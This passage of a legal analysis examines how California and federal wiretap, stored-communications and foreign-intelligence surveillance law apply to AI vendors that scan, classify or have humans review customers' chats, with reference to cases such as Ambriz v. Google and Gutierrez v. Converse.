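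In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, Misael Ambriz claimed that Google had listened in on his call to the phone company Verizon through its Cloud Contact Center AI. The product can talk to callers or support a human agent during the call, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in 2024 but let Ambriz amend it. Google then argued that it only supplied a tool. Its contracts prohibited it from using the calls without its business customers' permission, and it said it had not used them.

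In February 2025, Lin allowed the amended case to proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its AI models. She thought it would be wrong to read a requirement of actual use into the whole statute, according to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws*. In August, another judge in the same court applied the capability test to ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for restaurants including Domino's. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) recounts that the plaintiff had given her name, address and credit card details when she ordered a pizza. ConverseNow disclosed in its privacy policy that it could use callers' data to improve its services.

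The strongest decision for the other side is *Gutierrez v. Converse*. The Ninth Circuit upheld judgment for the shoe company because the plaintiff had no evidence of an actual interception, and a vendor's technical ability to read chats was not enough.

These decisions conflict less than they seem to. At the start of a lawsuit, a customer cannot know what happens inside a vendor's system, so it makes some sense to let her sue over what the vendor could do. After both sides have exchanged evidence, she should be able to show what it did. But getting that far is expensive, which gives companies a strong reason to settle. In April 2026, Loring and colleagues still described the law as unsettled. Plaintiffs had filed more chatbot wiretap suits in 2025 than in the previous several years combined, and a California bill that would have exempted ordinary commercial uses had stalled.

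The capability test gives little weight to contractual promises like the one Google made. If the chemical manufacturer's Californian branch put a vendor's chatbot on its website, a contract clause barring human review would not prove that the vendor was unable to use the chats. A technical barrier, such as the isolated hardware OpenAI is testing, would be a better defence.

Safety monitoring could also cause problems under the more lenient extension test. Unlike a tape recorder, an AI vendor scans its business customers' traffic partly to enforce its own usage policy and protect its own reputation. A plaintiff could call these independent purposes even if only software does the scanning. *Ambriz* and *ConverseNow* do not settle this, because they concerned the use of data to improve products. The vendor could answer that a business wants its chatbot protected from misuse, but that answer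 is weaker when the monitor looks for misuse by the business itself.

### Are AI chats protected communications?

Once a provider has stored a prompt, a second federal law, the Stored Communications Act, limits who can get it. The act lets providers look at messages stored on their own systems but restricts when they can disclose them. Police generally need a warrant to get the contents.

The Wiretap Act may give providers an odd incentive to store prompts. According to the Justice Department's archived guidance, interception must happen while a message is being transmitted. On that view, a provider that stores prompts for 30 days and searches them later may face less risk under the Act than one that scans them live and deletes them at once, even though the second arguably protects privacy better. The second provider could argue that transmission has ended by the time its servers process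 a prompt, so a live scan isn't an interception either.

All this assumes that a prompt to a machine counts as a communication. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn's Stanford analysis based on a March 2026 lecture, argues that it does. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that passes between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no person is on the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents. Pfefferkorn sees no reason to treat prompts differently and thinks a model's answers qualify too. The surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell reach a similar conclusion from the law's legislative history.

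Federal agents have acted as if Pfefferkorn were right. A Homeland Security agent in Maine relied on the act when he applied for a warrant to make OpenAI identify the user behind a particular prompt. The FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. These cases are weak evidence of official policy. Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the first agent may have copied a standard form, and the second warrant is sealed.

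Fewer people openly defend the opposing view. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that panelists at a 2026 conference thought chats could reasonably count as protected contents, but conceded that a court might decide otherwise because of the act's outdated definitions.

Perhaps the best argument against strong protection under the Stored Communications Act is that the AI company is the recipient of the prompt. The act allows disclosure with an intended recipient's consent, much as someone who receives a letter may show it to the police. If a court accepted this argument, a company that called itself a party to the conversation to defeat a wiretap claim would weaken its users' protection under the act. Pfefferkorn's comparison with websites does not fully answer the argument, because a website is also the recipient of what its visitors type.

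The debate makes little practical difference to scanning, because the act lets OpenAI search the chats it stores even if the act protects them, and OpenAI needs no permission under the act if it doesn't.

Whether the act applies matters much more for disclosure. If the act protects chats, OpenAI needs a legal exception before it can volunteer them to the police. One exception covers emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury, which is close to OpenAI's standard before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which required an imminent threat. OpenAI would find it harder to hand over a suspicious chat that showed no urgent danger unless police had a warrant. If the act does not apply, the company could volunteer whatever its contracts, its privacy policy and other laws allow. Police could also try to obtain chats with a subpoena, which is easier to get than a warrant, although the Fourth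 Amendment might stop them.

OpenAI requires a valid warrant or its equivalent before it discloses users' content, while xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant."

Pfefferkorn also worries about reverse warrants, in which police describe a prompt and ask who typed it. Police made similar requests to Google for phones that had been near a crime scene. At their height, these made up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An AI company that stored no text would have no prompts to search, but if it kept its classifiers' labels, police might ask for every account flagged for chemical weapons in a given month. The employee with the solvent report could then be put on a list of suspects even though her prompt no longer existed.

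### When only the government's software looks

The same question arises on a much larger scale in surveillance by American intelligence agencies. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American companies have helped them collect the messages of foreigners abroad, along with many messages that Americans wrote or received. Federal appeals courts have accepted this collection but disagree about what the agencies may do with the messages afterwards.

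An analyst who searches the data must have a foreign-intelligence purpose and record the facts that justify the search. In 2023, the National Security Agency (NSA) excluded what it called processing from its definition of a search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, explains the change. Processing includes any action a machine starts in order to "identify, curate, label, or organize" messages. It does not include showing the results to a person or acting on them automatically.

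The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, approved this. It reasoned that labelling a message hardly affects anyone's privacy as long as the message stays in the database and nobody uses what the software found. In some cases, software might protect privacy. For example, one NSA system selected smaller sets of messages that were less likely than the full collection to contain Americans' information. In 2024, the court accepted a CIA tool that processes messages as they arrive but returns information only when an analyst runs a proper search.

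For the surveillance court, a search that ends in automatic action counts even if no analyst sees the result, but not every machine operation on a message is a separate search. Some judges would give Americans more protection. The Second Circuit, for instance, held that each search for an American's information must be reasonable in its own right, whereas the surveillance court judges the programme's rules as a whole.

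### Human observability as the test

The surveillance court did not explain in detail why processing intrudes less than human review. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes human observability as the reason. On this view, software can transform private information inside a closed system without intruding on anyone's privacy. Intrusion becomes possible when the system outputs something a person can observe.

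In 2005, the judge Richard Posner argued that machines cannot invade privacy by themselves. Matthew Tokson later argued that the harm comes from exposure to an observer who can judge us and impose social sanctions. Bruce Boyden called a computer a tool that people may use to spy on others but that "cannot itself spy on people." The Fourth Amendment scholar Orin Kerr interprets the Supreme Court's decisions to mean that a search depends on human observation, but he excludes AI-based searches from his analysis because the technology is opaque.

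This rule matches an intuition most people have. The employee who asked Claude about her headaches would probably mind a colleague reading the conversation more than a spam filter processing it. The rule would also give agencies and companies a reason to have software narrow down the messages before a person opens any.

The surveillance court itself raised the difficult case: an algorithm could analyse an American's messages and, without any official looking at them, put her on a no-fly list. She would still be stopped at the airport. Content moderation already works like this on many platforms, and an AI provider does the same when it suspends an account based on a classifier's score.

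*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* replies that the no-fly listing is observable, so the test covers it. But the note defines "observable" broadly, to include anything that people can perceive or interact with. If every practical effect counts, the test becomes whether the software's analysis changed anything for the person, and the human observer no longer matters much. The broad version is still better, because a test that excluded such effects would miss serious harms, but "human observability" is then a misleading name for it.

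Even under the broad version, labelled messages in a database count as inert until someone retrieves them, which gives little weight to what may happen later. Labels make it much easier for a future investigator to find everyone who wrote about a given subject, and people who know this may write less freely. *Ambriz* takes nearly the opposite approach. There, it was enough at the outset that Google could have used the conversation, even if nothing had yet come out of its system.

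### Three monitors under each test

Suppose the chemical manufacturer's California branch uses an AI vendor that could monitor the branch's chats by looking only at metadata, running a classifier that outputs a label, or having an employee read the text. The table shows how each test applies to these choices. The last two tests were designed for government surveillance, so they apply to a private vendor only by analogy.

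| Test | Metadata only | Classifier with a label | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | No contents acquired | Probably acquires contents, if it scans in transit | Acquires contents, if the text was captured in transit |
| California, extension test | Monitor learns no contents | Risky if the vendor scans for its own purposes | Same risk, with more obvious reading |
| California, capability test | Depends on what the vendor could do with the chat | Same | Same |
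| Surveillance court's test | A search if an analyst retrieves the records | Processing, until someone sees or acts on the result | A search |
| Human observability | Matters once the records have a visible use | Matters once the label has a visible use | Matters at once |

Under the capability test, the choice of monitor makes little difference. The vendor's model has to process the text to answer it, so even a vendor that monitors only metadata may be able to use the chat for other purposes. The surveillance court's test also applies to a metadata monitor, because the rules for Section 702 searches cover "noncontents" as well as contents.

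The classifier causes the most disagreement. Its label may count as contents under the Wiretap Act while its work counts as mere processing under the surveillance court's test. If the vendor suspends the branch's account because the solvent report scored high, the observability test applies even though nobody has read the report.

Human review is the clearest case of reading, but it can be lawful. A reviewer can open the report without violating either wiretap statute if everyone involved has agreed to it. Scanning the same report with a classifier may be illegal if no one has consented and no exception applies.
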